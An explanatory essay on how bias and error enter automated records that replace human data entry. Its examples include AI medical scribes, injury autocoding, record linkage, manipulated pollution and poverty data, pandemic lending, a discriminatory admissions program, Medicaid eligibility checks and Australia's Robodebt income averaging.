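# Bias in Automated Systems That Replace Human Data Entry: How It Enters, How It Is Found, and What Removing It Costs

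## What happens when a machine writes the record

An automated record is a data entry that a machine produces without a person typing it. Sensors log air pollution, payroll systems supply the income history behind a benefit claim, and software drafts clinical notes, sorts survey answers into categories and writes encyclopedia articles. A second system, or an official relying on one, acts on most of these records by paying a claim, flagging a patient or sending out an inspector.

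Clerks and professionals used to make these entries. They mistyped, they let prejudice affect what they wrote, and some of them lied. People disagree about what follows from replacing them. One camp wants automation because a machine has no grudges and can't be bribed. Another expects the bias to reappear in the system's design, in the data it learned from and in the people it fails to cover. A third would keep a named person answerable for each record, however it was made. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of where errors can enter a record and how they would be found.

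### From the consulting room to the decision

An AI scribe, for example, is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, a job once done by the doctor, a typist or a human scribe in the room. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes a chain in which each stage works only on the output of the one before it. The software that writes the note has only a transcript of the conversation, so a word missing from the transcript is usually missing from the note.

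The process starts when a microphone in a phone or laptop turns sound into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second. The recording misses anything silent, such as a wince, a swelling the doctor sees but does not mention, or reasoning she keeps to herself. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) points out that a human scribe might have noted the patient's body language or visible distress.

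In the next step, transcription, speech-recognition software looks for the words that best fit both the sound and the speech patterns it learned. When people talk fast or over each other, several versions may fit. The software also has to work out who said what. If it gets that wrong, a doctor's question about chest pain can enter the note as the patient's complaint. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that an AI scribe at a Dutch-language cardiology clinic turned the drug name pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, which means plant care. A human typist who had never heard of pantoprazole would still have known that the doctor was naming a medicine.

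The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A transcript with three wrong words, two missing and one added per hundred spoken has a rate of 6%. Every word counts the same, which is a weakness in medicine. Topaz and colleagues describe an older dictation system that produced "no vascular flow" when the doctor had said "normal vascular flow", an error that led to an unnecessary procedure. In a 500-word report, that mistake would add 0.2 percentage points to the word error rate.

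A language model (software that builds text by predicting likely continuations) extracts the information a note needs from the transcript and drafts the note in the clinic's chosen format. The doctor then reads, edits and signs it. Some scribes can also fill in fields of the patient's electronic record directly once a hospital integrates them with its systems, as *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* explains in its account of a rollout in England.

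Insurers and statisticians need categories more than prose, so the next stage is coding. Trained staff used to read each text and assign the codes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has documented the change better than most in its yearly survey of workplace injuries. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Alexander Measure, 2017) gives the example of a nurse who strained her lower back catching a patient who slipped. The text describing her injury is turned into separate codes for her occupation, the strain, the lower back, the overexertion and the patient as its source. The Bureau's software computes a probability for every possible code and picks the highest. To automate only part of the work, the Bureau sets a threshold, and the software assigns a code only when the probability clears it. Staff did all of this coding until the 2014 survey, when the software assigned 26%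 of occupation codes and no codes of any other type. By the 2023 survey, it assigned between 72% and 89% of the codes of each type, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025).

A record also has to reach the right person's file. Matching software compares names, birth dates, addresses and identity numbers, weighs the agreements and disagreements, and links two records if the evidence is strong enough. A missed match splits one patient's history in two, and a false match puts a stranger's results into it. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used method on four Indiana databases and found that it did worse where details such as race or ethnicity were missing or in conflict. The paper also cites earlier work in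 which patients whose names do not follow Western conventions had more matching errors of both kinds. Registration clerks used to settle such questions at the desk, and their mistakes still affect the records that the software has to match. By one estimate quoted in the paper, human error at registration causes up to 92% of duplicate hospital records.

A clerk facing an empty box could ask the patient or leave it empty. Data teams commonly replace a missing value with one from similar cases, extrapolate it, or delete the case. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, warn that blanks may be more common among marginalised people. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* linked the health records of 5.86 million people in the United States to census data and found that race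 and ethnicity were missing considerably more often for Asian, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients than for others. Any rule for filling blanks therefore determines more of the record for those groups. A language model may also fill gaps without being asked. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes an outpatient trial in which staff found weights, blood pressures, drug allergies and smoking habits in the scribe's drafts that no one had discussed.

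The last stage is the decision, which is not always made by a doctor. Clinical data now feed models that predict illness, sort patients by risk and prompt treatment, and *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* warns that an invented or omitted detail can reach all of them. For this reason the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), written for the British government, insists on judging the whole process, including the human steps, rather than the algorithm alone. Before automation, a person handled the record at nearly every stage and could notice if it looked odd. With an AI scribe, the main check is the clinician who signs the note and remains responsible for its contents.

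### Slips, prejudice and manipulation

Automation is supposed to cure three faults of human entry, and they have little in common beyond the keyboard.

*Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* (2012) lists six accidental errors people made when copying 1,100 values from lung-function tests: two wrong record numbers, two wrong dates, a wrong height, and a man entered as a woman. Automated extraction from the same reports gave fully reproducible results. Such copying errors are rare, though. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled studies published between 1978 and 2008 and found error rates of 0.29% of fields when one person types the data and 0.14% when two people type it independently and a third settles the differences. Optical scanning, the automation of that period, had an error rate of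 0.74%, but that estimate is uncertain enough that scanning may have been no worse than a single typist. The highest of these rates, 6.57%, was for abstraction, in which someone reads a medical record and picks out the values a study needs. That is more than twenty times the rate for a single typist, and AI scribes and automatic coders now do this kind of reading and choosing.

A prejudiced clerk may record the same facts differently depending on who is being described. A clerk who expects a certain kind of applicant to exaggerate may write "claims to have pain" for that applicant and "has pain" for another, without noticing the difference. The same pattern can arise without a prejudiced clerk. The census linkage study found signs that some conflicting entries came from medical practices whose forms had no box for Hispanic ethnicity or allowed only one race per patient.

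Manipulation means deliberately falsifying or slanting a record for gain. Medical notes offer a financial motive because they determine the billing codes, and some codes pay more than others. *Policy brief*, a 2025 article on scribes and billing, observes that vendors who once sold scribes as a relief for tired doctors now also sell them as a source of revenue. Thorough coding is legitimate and often overdue, but the incentive to take it too far exists whether a person or a machine drafts the note.

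A remedy for one kind of fault can leave the others untouched. Double entry catches slips because two clerks seldom hit the same wrong key. It doesn't catch mistakes that come from an assumption both clerks share, or a figure that somebody falsified before it reached them.

### Random error and bias

Schwartz and colleagues distinguish random error, which may distort any single result but "balances out on the average", from bias, which distorts systematically. If a pollution sensor reads two units high on some days and two units low on as many others, its yearly average will be about right. If it always reads two units low, the average will be two units low as well, however many readings it takes. Bias, then, is error that leans in one direction or falls more heavily on one group. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation uses the word more narrowly, for a skew that is also unfair, but people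 have to find a skew before they can judge whether it is unfair.

Random errors can average out across a dataset, but that doesn't help a patient whose allergy is missing from the record. In yes-or-no records, they often don't average out even in the totals. Suppose 200 people in 1,000 have a condition, and a careless clerk enters the wrong answer for 5% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. The clerk misses 10 of the 200 and wrongly marks 40 of the other 800, so the file shows 230 cases. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites a related result that a machine learning system trained on labels with random errors can still be systematically biased.

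The standard tool for yes-or-no records is the confusion matrix, a table with four cells. True positives have the condition and are marked as having it. False negatives have it but are not marked. False positives are marked but do not have it, and true negatives neither have it nor are marked. The base rate is the share of the group that has the condition.

Most of the quarrels over fairness concern which cells to divide by which. The methodology of Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* takes one cell, the false positives (FP), and divides it by three different totals:

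- False positive rate = FP / (FP + true negatives). Among people who do not have the property, this is the share wrongly marked as having it.
- False discovery rate = FP / (FP + true positives). Among people marked as having the property, this is the share wrongly marked.
- False positive share = FP / everyone in the group.

In a hypothetical example, a machine reads the notes of two groups, A and B, each with 1,000 people, 20% of whom have a condition. It catches 95% of the true cases in A but only 75% in B, perhaps because it transcribes B's speech less well. In both groups, it wrongly marks 2% of the people without the condition as having it.

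| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 190 | 150 |
| False negatives | 10 | 50 |
| False positives | 16 | 16 |
| True negatives | 784 | 784 |
| Recorded as having the condition | 206 (20.6%) | 166 (16.6%) |
| Correct records | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| False positive rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| False discovery rate | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| False positive share | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The file shows a gap of four points between two groups that do not differ. A health department working from it would think the condition nearly a quarter more common in Group A and might send its money there. Yet the machine is right more than 93% of the time in both groups, and a buyer who saw only the combined accuracy of 95.4% would probably be pleased. The gap comes from false negatives, so checking for false positives would not expose it, since the false positive rate and the false positive share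 are the same in both groups. Group A's total is nearly right partly by luck, because its 16 false positives more than offset 10 missed cases. Group B also has 16 false positives, but they offset less than a third of its 50 missed cases.

### Measured against what?

The table depends on knowing who truly has the condition. In practice, that knowledge usually comes from another record, which a person usually made.

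In Measure's study, the Bureau hid the original codes for 1,000 injury cases and sent each case to three experts in different regions, who coded it independently. National office staff then settled the disagreements. Judged against the resulting codes, the newest software made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the Bureau's manual process. But in a sample of 1,000 cases, pairs of regional experts had agreed only 70.4% of the time. Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real ambiguity. For example, a worker who gives his job as "firefighter/paramedic" fits two codes, but the rules allow only one. Matching records has a firmer standard, because two files either describe the same person or don't, even if the files don't contain enough information to tell. When Barboi and colleagues had two people judge whether pairs of records belonged to the same patient, the two agreed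 on 96.1% of pairs.

Correct answers are hardest to establish in annotation, the assigning of categories such as "hostile" to a text or image. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that most measures of fairness need accurate labels, but labels for categories such as bullying come from human judgement and may carry human bias. Its remedy is to have an expert in the written policy decide a subset of cases, which helps to the extent that the expert and the policy can be trusted. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the same task to a new pair of people to estimate how much of the machine's error comes from the task's ambiguity. They caution that a machine tuned to match its human labels more closely than that ambiguity allows may be picking up the labellers' biases.

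The worst case for an audit is when its reviewers share the machine's bias. Suppose the reviewers who set the standard for group B overlook the same 50 people the machine missed, because the machine learned from notes written by doctors who also overlooked such people. The audit then counts those 50 as true negatives, finds no missed cases in B, and puts the machine's accuracy there at 98.4%, one percentage point higher than in A.

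## The case for taking people out of data entry

An official whose promotion depends on a number has a reason to distort it, so someone else, or a machine, should enter it. This is the simplest argument for automation, and it doesn't require machines to be especially accurate. A faulty sensor may read low every day, but the error doesn't come from an incentive to misreport.

Supporters of automation also object that clerks may judge people by group, as researchers have found some clinicians doing in their notes. Even honest and careful people disagree, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' expert injury coders did. Software that applies one fixed rule gives the same answer to the same facts every time. An outsider can rerun the rule, test it on an awkward case and, if the rule is wrong, correct it once for everybody.

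The strongest evidence for this view concerns the motive to cheat, and it comes from air pollution monitors in China.

### Pollution readings in Chinese cities

China's central government promotes local officials partly on whether they meet its targets, and in the 2010s cleaner air became an important one. The same officials collected the pollution data and benefited from the economic growth that came with dirty air. The central government had no easy way to check their reports, so an official with a bad month could leave out the smoggiest hours or report a lower figure. The public was suspicious of the official statistics. From 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing tweeted its own hourly readings of fine particles, which were typically higher.

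The government then automated its network, with deadlines at the start of 2013 and 2014 for the first two groups of cities. Most of the money went on sensors for pollutants that cities had not reported before. For PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across), the cities kept their old instruments and methods, but the readings now went to the central government in real time, appeared on public websites every hour and set off an alert if readings from nearby stations conflicted. A sudden change in reported PM10 at the switch would therefore point to what people had been doing to the figures after the instruments produced them.

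Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, collected the switch dates for 123 cities with 654 monitoring stations and compared each station's readings just before and just after. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Air quality drifts with the seasons and the weather, but it shouldn't leap on the day a city connects a data feed. In simplified form, they estimated:

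reported PM10 = a + b × after + c × days + d × (after × days) + adjustments

Here "after" is 0 before the switch and 1 from then on, "days" counts the days from the switch, and the adjustments account for weather, time of year and differences between stations. The terms c and d let pollution drift at one rate before the switch and another after it, so b measures only the jump.

Reported pollution jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre when monitoring was automated. Greenstone and colleagues call this a 35% increase because they compare it with the average after automation, 99.5. Compared with the average cities had reported beforehand, about 84, the increase was more than 40%.

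Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump on the day of the switch, and neither did readings from US consulates in five Chinese cities, which suggests that the air itself had not become dirtier. Some cities automated before their deadline and might have picked a clean season to hide the jump in reported PM10, but the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that waited for the deadline. Stricter rules on how many hours of data a daily average needed couldn't account for it either. The most informative comparison is with two gases that the same network measured. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6% at the switch, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. Officials had little to gain by understating these gases, because PM10 determined a city's official pollution index more than 90% of the time.

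Seven to twelve months after automation, reported PM10 was still about 24% higher relative to cities that had not yet automated, though this estimate is less certain than those for the earlier months.

Officials in some cities seem to have reported honestly all along. Of the 74 cities with records complete enough to judge separately, 33 had a statistically significant jump in readings after automation, and in 12 the estimated jump exceeded 75 micrograms. Readings at one station in the city of Zhuzhou were around 11 micrograms before automation and several times higher afterwards, while those at a station in Beijing hardly changed. Under-reporting was more common in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, where honest figures would have hurt officials most. The share of a city's civil servants convicted of corruption did not by itself predict under-reporting. The incentive to under-report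 seems to have mattered more than general dishonesty, although these are only correlations across a few dozen cities.

Residents had been relying on the false figures. After automation, online searches for anti-haze masks tripled, and searches for air filters rose by between 17% and 28%, depending on the version of the study. The corrected numbers can't fully explain these increases, because mask searches rose sharply even in cities with no sign of under-reporting. The government was also doing more to inform people about pollution at the time.

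Greenstone and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2022 with the same headline figure. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced its results and found that they still held with different weather data and other statistical choices. One alternative set of weather variables produced a jump in the satellite data for part of the sample, but the jump was too small to matter and did not appear in the full sample.

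The main finding is solid, but it is narrower than "machines measure better than people", because the sensors were already in place. Automation removed the people who selected and forwarded the readings, and it delivered the data to a central government that wanted accurate data. A live feed would have achieved little if the ministry receiving it had also preferred low numbers. Local governments also adapted by concentrating their clean-up efforts near the monitors.

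The temptation isn't unique to China. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a test for whether US local governments skip pollution sampling when they expect bad air. They first applied it to a Jersey City monitor that was suspected of having been shut down deliberately.

### Poverty scores in Colombia

In the 1990s, Colombia left data entry to people but had a formula make the judgement. For its Census of the Poor, municipal interviewers went door to door asking families about their housing, utilities, schooling and earnings. A computer program from the central government turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance.

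Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. In the early years, the distribution of scores was fairly smooth. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the distribution dropped sharply at the cutoff of 47, with many more people just under it than just over it, and the drop grew over time.

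Researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers to find out how the cheating worked. Most of the scores matched, so the cheating had generally been done by changing the answers, not by overwriting the final score. There were cruder cases too, such as four municipalities with scores that no combination of answers could produce. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month, and 97% of them fell below the cutoff. In a national survey taken in 1993, before anyone had a reason to cheat, only half of respondents fell below it. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people in a single day. They came from different neighbourhoods, but all had the same recorded schooling, earnings and possessions, and all scored 31.

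A recession in 1999 might have pushed more families below the line, but it wouldn't have made them cluster just under it. When Camacho and Conover applied the formula to household surveys that had no bearing on benefits, they found no cliff. In the official scores, the cliff was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before the next one. That timing suggests politicians were trading eligibility for votes. A rough estimate is that three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. Some may have been poor enough to deserve help anyway, in which case the formula was at fault as well as the officials.

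The formula applied one rule correctly to everyone, but it was given false answers. Supporters of automation see this as a reason to automate further and get the answers from a source other than a clerk's data entry. But the case weakens their other claim, that a rule open to inspection is safer, because officials inspected this one and learned which answers to change.

### Pandemic loans in the United States

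Prejudice is harder to catch than falsification. A prejudiced clerk may believe every word she writes, and a bank that turns down a Black-owned firm can usually point to the risk of default. Banks lost that excuse under the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent about $800 billion to American businesses during the Covid pandemic. The government guaranteed each loan in full, set the same terms for everyone and fixed the amount at 2.5 times the firm's monthly payroll.

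Private lenders handed out the money. Many received far more applications than they could handle and had to choose which to process first. For each application, lenders had to check payroll documents, enter the figures and confirm that the firm was eligible. Fintech lenders, which are online firms built around software, had automated this work. Small banks mostly relied on staff, who had a good deal of discretion.

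Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied whether the difference mattered to Black-owned firms. They inferred owners' race from names and locations, much as a loan officer might, and got similar results for the smaller group of owners who had stated their race. Black-owned firms received 3.3% of small banks' loans, 6.2% of loans from the four largest banks and 26.5% of fintech loans.

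Those shares alone prove little, because Black-owned firms were generally smaller and more often in places with few bank branches. A better test comes from 20 small and medium-sized banks that automated partway through the program. They outsourced processing to software firms, and customers typically saw the same bank website as before. Howell and colleagues compared these banks with similar ones that did not automate, before and after the change. The table shows their main estimates and the same estimates adjusted for loan size, location, industry and other features of the firm.

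| Difference for Black-owned firms, in percentage points | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of borrowing from a fintech lender | +40 | +12.1 |
| Likelihood of borrowing from a small bank | −31 | −8.2 |
| Share of a bank's loans after it automated | +6 | +4.3 |

About 70% of the fintech gap disappears when similar firms are compared. Automation may still explain some of that 70%, since software makes small loans cheaper to process and customers don't need a branch nearby. But reaching smaller firms is a different benefit from removing prejudice. At the banks that automated, most of the effect remains after adjusting for differences between firms. Before the change, these banks made 4.4% of their loans to Black-owned firms, so a rise of 4.3 percentage points nearly doubled the share.

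Lendio, an online loan marketplace, sent about 280,000 completed applications to banks and fintech lenders more or less at random. Applicants had no say in where theirs went, so a preference for fintech lenders among Black-owned firms would not explain differences in approval. Fintech lenders approved Black-owned firms as often as others, but at conventional lenders those firms were 3.9 percentage points, or about 12%, less likely to get a loan. They were also more likely to end up with no loan from any lender if Lendio had sent their application to a conventional one. Black-owned firms relied more on fintech lenders in places with more racist Google searches and stronger bias on psychological tests, and bank automation increased lending to them more in those places.

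This is good evidence that taking people out of the process reduced discrimination, but weaker evidence about data entry in particular. Many of the 20 banks bought software that read the documents, checked for fraud and made the lending decision, and the study can't separate the effects of those steps. Howell and colleagues measured who got loans and didn't compare the payroll figures with a human-checked sample, though they found no sign that differences in fraud explained the pattern. An ordinary lender would also have to predict who will repay, and a model that does this can introduce biases that couldn't arise in this program. One author works for Ocrolus, a company that digitises financial documents for lenders, and another is an unpaid contractor there.

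### Proving discrimination

An applicant for benefits may suspect that a clerk writes "uncooperative" more often about people with foreign surnames. The clerk may sincerely deny it. An investigator can't test her by sending her the same applicant twice under different names, because she would remember the first visit. With software, the investigator can enter the same case thousands of times and change only the surname.

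Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, because investigators can examine and question the whole decision process. Designers also have to be specific, which makes trade-offs visible. A caseworker can go for years without saying how poor a family must be to qualify for subsidised insurance. With a cutoff of 47, people can see that a family on 48 doesn't qualify, and they can argue about whether 47 is right.

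Bias should also be easier to correct in a program than in people. An agency can fix one program and apply the fix everywhere, whereas a training course for hundreds of clerks may change what they say in class but little about how they work.

The Colombian fraud illustrates the benefit, even though people committed it. Because a formula produced the poverty scores, Camacho and Conover could recalculate them, spot impossible ones and look for a cluster at the cutoff. If officials had judged poverty by eye, there would have been no cutoff to examine.

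But the argument depends on investigators having access to the system. A hospital could test an AI scribe by having actors read the same script in different accents and comparing the notes. A patient who thinks her note is wrong usually can't run this test, and the vendor may have updated the software since her appointment. The hospital's test would show only that the notes differ. Finding out why may require the training data, which the vendor may not release.

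The system's goal also matters, and the official description of that goal may be incomplete. If a vendor tunes a scribe to capture every billable item, the hospital's finance department may think its notes are excellent while an insurer thinks they are padded. An investigator who knows only that the scribe is supposed to write "accurate notes" will have trouble showing which is right.

People aren't quite as opaque as the argument suggests. Howell and colleagues found unequal treatment at conventional lenders without knowing what any loan officer was thinking, but they needed a marketplace that happened to assign a very large number of applications to lenders almost at random. The real advantage of software is that an investigator with access to it can test a single complaint.

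Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the benefits "do not happen automatically" and call for legal requirements and safeguards. Colombia's second Census of the Poor, which began in 2003, suggests that these could be difficult to write. The government changed the questionnaire and kept the new formula secret, which made it harder for officials to work out which answers to change, but also harder for families to check their own scores. It could have shown the formula to independent auditors while keeping it from the people who typed the answers, or published the formula and taken the answers from records that no mayor could edit.

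## The case that bias moves into the system's design and data

Critics of automation argue that every automated record contains its designers' judgement. If Colombia had taken its information about families from records that no mayor could edit, somebody would still have had to choose the records. Tax files would have missed people who worked for cash, and a large electricity bill could have made a crowded household look well off. A few officials in the capital would have decided how to handle such problems for the whole country before scoring a single family. Designers make these judgements earlier than clerks would, there are fewer designers than clerks, and the people in the records rarely learn what the designers decided.

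Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) set out an early version of this view, sorting biases by origin. Some exist in society, or in the designers' attitudes, before the system is built. Others come from technical limits, such as a screen with room for only the first few options. The rest emerge in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers expected.

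Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, made a similar case about software that learns from past records, and warned that fixing it would take more than eliminating prejudice. Their summary for the US agency that polices job discrimination, *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), starts with how the problem is defined. An employer who wants software to find "good" applicants has to define "good" in terms a computer can measure, such as high sales or long service. Reasonable people would choose different definitions, and each may favour a different group. Evolv, a vendor that predicted how soon workers would quit, found that commuting distance was one of the best predictors, but left it out because in a segregated city it is also a clue to race.

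Bechmann and Bowker (2019), in *Unsupervised by any other name*, examined the human choices involved in unsupervised machine learning, where nobody gives the model categories in advance. They ran a topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, on content from Facebook news feeds. Someone still had to decide how many topics the model should find, what to remove from the text as meaningless, and what to call each group. Bechmann and Bowker found such choices at five steps: defining the task, selecting data, picking a model, preparing the data, and training and deploying the model. Their examples illustrate where judgement enters but don't measure how much bias it causes.

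### What the categories leave out

The most direct of these choices is the list of permitted answers. Bechmann and Bowker also trained image-recognition software to classify whether a man or a woman had uploaded an ordinary Facebook picture. Because those were the only two answers, the software would mislabel anyone who was neither. More training pictures wouldn't fix this, and neither would an accuracy check that used the same two labels, because the check could count a wrong entry as correct.

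A clerk whose form has only two boxes can write in the margin or call whoever designed it. Arkansas removed that flexibility from home care for people with severe disabilities, as Joanna Redden describes in Scientific American's *The Harm That Data Do*. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. Under the new system, they helped people fill in a questionnaire and typed in the answers, and an algorithm set the hours. A nurse who noticed something that no question covered could no longer adjust the hours to account for it.

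Seven people sued, six of whom had lost more than 30% of their weekly hours. Officials defended the system as fair and objective, and the cuts alone don't prove the new figures were wrong, since nurses can be too generous. But a lawyer who obtained details of the algorithm through a court order found numerous problems with it, and the state stopped using it in 2018.

Adding more categories can create other problems. Bechmann and Bowker recall that paper forms with too few categories produced useless information, while people filled in forms with too many more or less at random. They expect automation to make this worse. Barocas and Selbst point out that a university's reputation may be a fair guide to most job applicants but a poor one to able people from groups who seldom attend famous universities. Judging those applicants equally well takes more detailed information, which an employer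 may decide is too expensive.

### Copying the people it replaced

Staff often can't explain how they make decisions, so a designer may infer the rules from their past decisions. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial by Lowry and Macpherson in the *British Medical Journal*, describes how this happened at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wanted to reduce the work of screening applicants and make it more consistent. He analysed how the selection panel made its choices and adjusted a computer program until, by 1979, its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The application form didn't ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth.

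In 1986, Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, happened to walk past an open office door and found out how the program worked. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking the administrator at the computer to enter an applicant as a white man. The program gave a score of 19, good enough for an interview. When the administrator changed only the applicant's race and sex, entering a non-white woman, the score rose to 37, which meant rejection.

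Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, then the regulator, whose inquiry found it guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The school may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of its roughly 2,000 applicants a year because of their sex or race. About 70% of interviewed candidates received an offer, so up to 42 of these applicants would have received one if they had done as well as the rest.

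Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system. That is probably mostly right, but the correlation doesn't prove it, because the program's scores could follow the panel's gradings closely overall and still rate women somewhat lower or higher than the panel did. The program also gave Franglen the consistency he wanted, which removed an element of luck. An applicant might once have reached a panel member with no prejudice, whereas the program applied the panel's typical prejudice to everyone.

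The case partly supports the claim that discrimination is easier to prove in software than in people. Collier had written four letters to the dean about how the school chose its students, and the only reply didn't address his concerns. He got his proof from two changes on a screen. But a senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and seen nothing wrong. The administrator had raised the problem in 1984, and his manager had told him to keep it confidential. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, many of the staff didn't know what the program contained, and those who knew didn't report the bias. Comparing student numbers with another school's wouldn't have raised much suspicion either, since 12% of the school's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, also in London.

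Franglen wrote his program by hand, so a colleague could have read it and found the penalty for race. Jarke, Prietl and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Regimes*, point out that with machine learning the rules come from the data, and an investigator has to study the training data and the people who chose it as well as the code. The bias may also be less explicit, since software can learn to discriminate by sex from records that don't mention it. Barocas and Selbst note that if an employer has always turned down graduates of women's colleges, software trained on its decisions may learn to do the same.

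### People the databases miss

An automated check can find only what is in the databases it searches. A study of Facebook, however large, leaves out everyone who doesn't use Facebook. Bechmann and Bowker give another example, from the Brazilian rainforest, where scientists routinely discard sensor readings that fall outside a permitted range. Officials in Chinese cities could leave out readings from the smoggiest hours to protect their careers. A filter that treats extreme readings as faults could delete the same readings without anyone being dishonest.

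Such gaps may soon affect Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Under a 2025 law, adults who became eligible through the Affordable Care Act must work, do another approved activity or show that they are exempt, and states must check their eligibility at least twice a year. In September 2026, Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout—If Deployed Carefully* reported that 44 state programs had to recheck the eligibility of millions of people by January 2027. Six agencies had committed to using AI tools, and 21 more were considering it. As of early December 2026, the deadline is less than a month away, so most of the effect on enrolment is still to come.

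Who loses insurance will depend largely on what a state does when a search finds nothing. Suppose 2,000 people all work enough to keep their insurance. Half are on company payrolls, and half clean houses or look after children for cash. A search of payroll databases might confirm 950 of the payroll workers but only 300 of the cash workers. If the state treats an empty result as proof that a person isn't working, 50 payroll workers and 700 cash workers lose their insurance. If it uses the search only to approve people, nobody loses insurance because of the search, but staff have to contact the remaining 750 people.

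Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and Himaja Nagireddy, a doctoral student there, recommend something close to the approve-only version. They think AI could extract facts from payslips and approve clear cases in bulk, leaving staff more time for complicated ones. They are warier of using it to judge "medical frailty", an exemption for people whose conditions seriously limit their ability to work. But states have a reason to be less generous, because federal fraud rules can penalise them for keeping ineligible people enrolled. Many also lack time to look for better software. Thirty states plan to keep their current vendors, and 16 of these use a company whose earlier Medicaid systems made enough errors to prompt complaints to the Federal Trade Commission.

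The search will fail to link some people to their payroll records, and the state will be unable to distinguish them from people with no job. Matching software commonly gives each detail a weight. Let m be the probability that two records of the same person agree on surname, and u the probability that records of two different people agree by chance. Agreement adds log₂(m/u) to the matching score, and disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), a negative number.

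The values of m and u can differ between groups. If a name comes from another alphabet, clerks may spell it in several ways, which lowers m. If many families share a few surnames, u is higher. The table uses invented figures.

| | Most of the database | A group with variable spellings and shared surnames |
|---|---|---|
| m (same person, surnames agree) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| u (different people, surnames agree) | 0.001 | 0.05 |
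| Correct weight for agreement | +9.9 | +3.8 |
| Correct weight for disagreement | −4.3 | −1.7 |

A designer who estimates one pair of weights from the whole database will get weights close to those in the middle column and apply them to everybody. For the smaller group, a difference in spelling then counts far too heavily against a true match, and a shared surname counts far too heavily in favour of a false one. This could explain the matching errors, mentioned earlier, among patients whose names don't follow Western conventions.

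### Robodebt

Sometimes the database has the right person but the wrong kind of figure. Australia bases many benefits on fortnightly income, but its tax office held yearly totals. The government's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared the two to find people who had been overpaid. For many recipients, it spread the yearly total evenly across the year and treated the result as their fortnightly income.

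Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that income averaging assumed stable earnings all year. That was unlikely to be true for people without standard full-time hours. It was an especially poor assumption for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

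Suppose a woman earns 1,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing in them. Averaging her annual income of 13,000 dollars over 26 fortnights gives 500 dollars a fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that claimants can earn 100 dollars a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. The system would calculate that she had been overpaid by (500 − 100) × 0.5 = 200 dollars for each fortnight she claimed.

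| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| True earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | none (no benefit claimed) | $200 |
| False debt | $0 | $2,600 |

Averaging her yearly income gives the correct total but the wrong figure for every fortnight. The figure is 500 dollars too low in half the fortnights and 500 too high in the rest, and she claimed benefit only when it was too high. Many people claim benefit when they are earning little, so averaging tends to overstate their income for the fortnights they claimed. It could also favour someone who earned more while on benefit than at other times, but that mistake wouldn't produce a debt notice.

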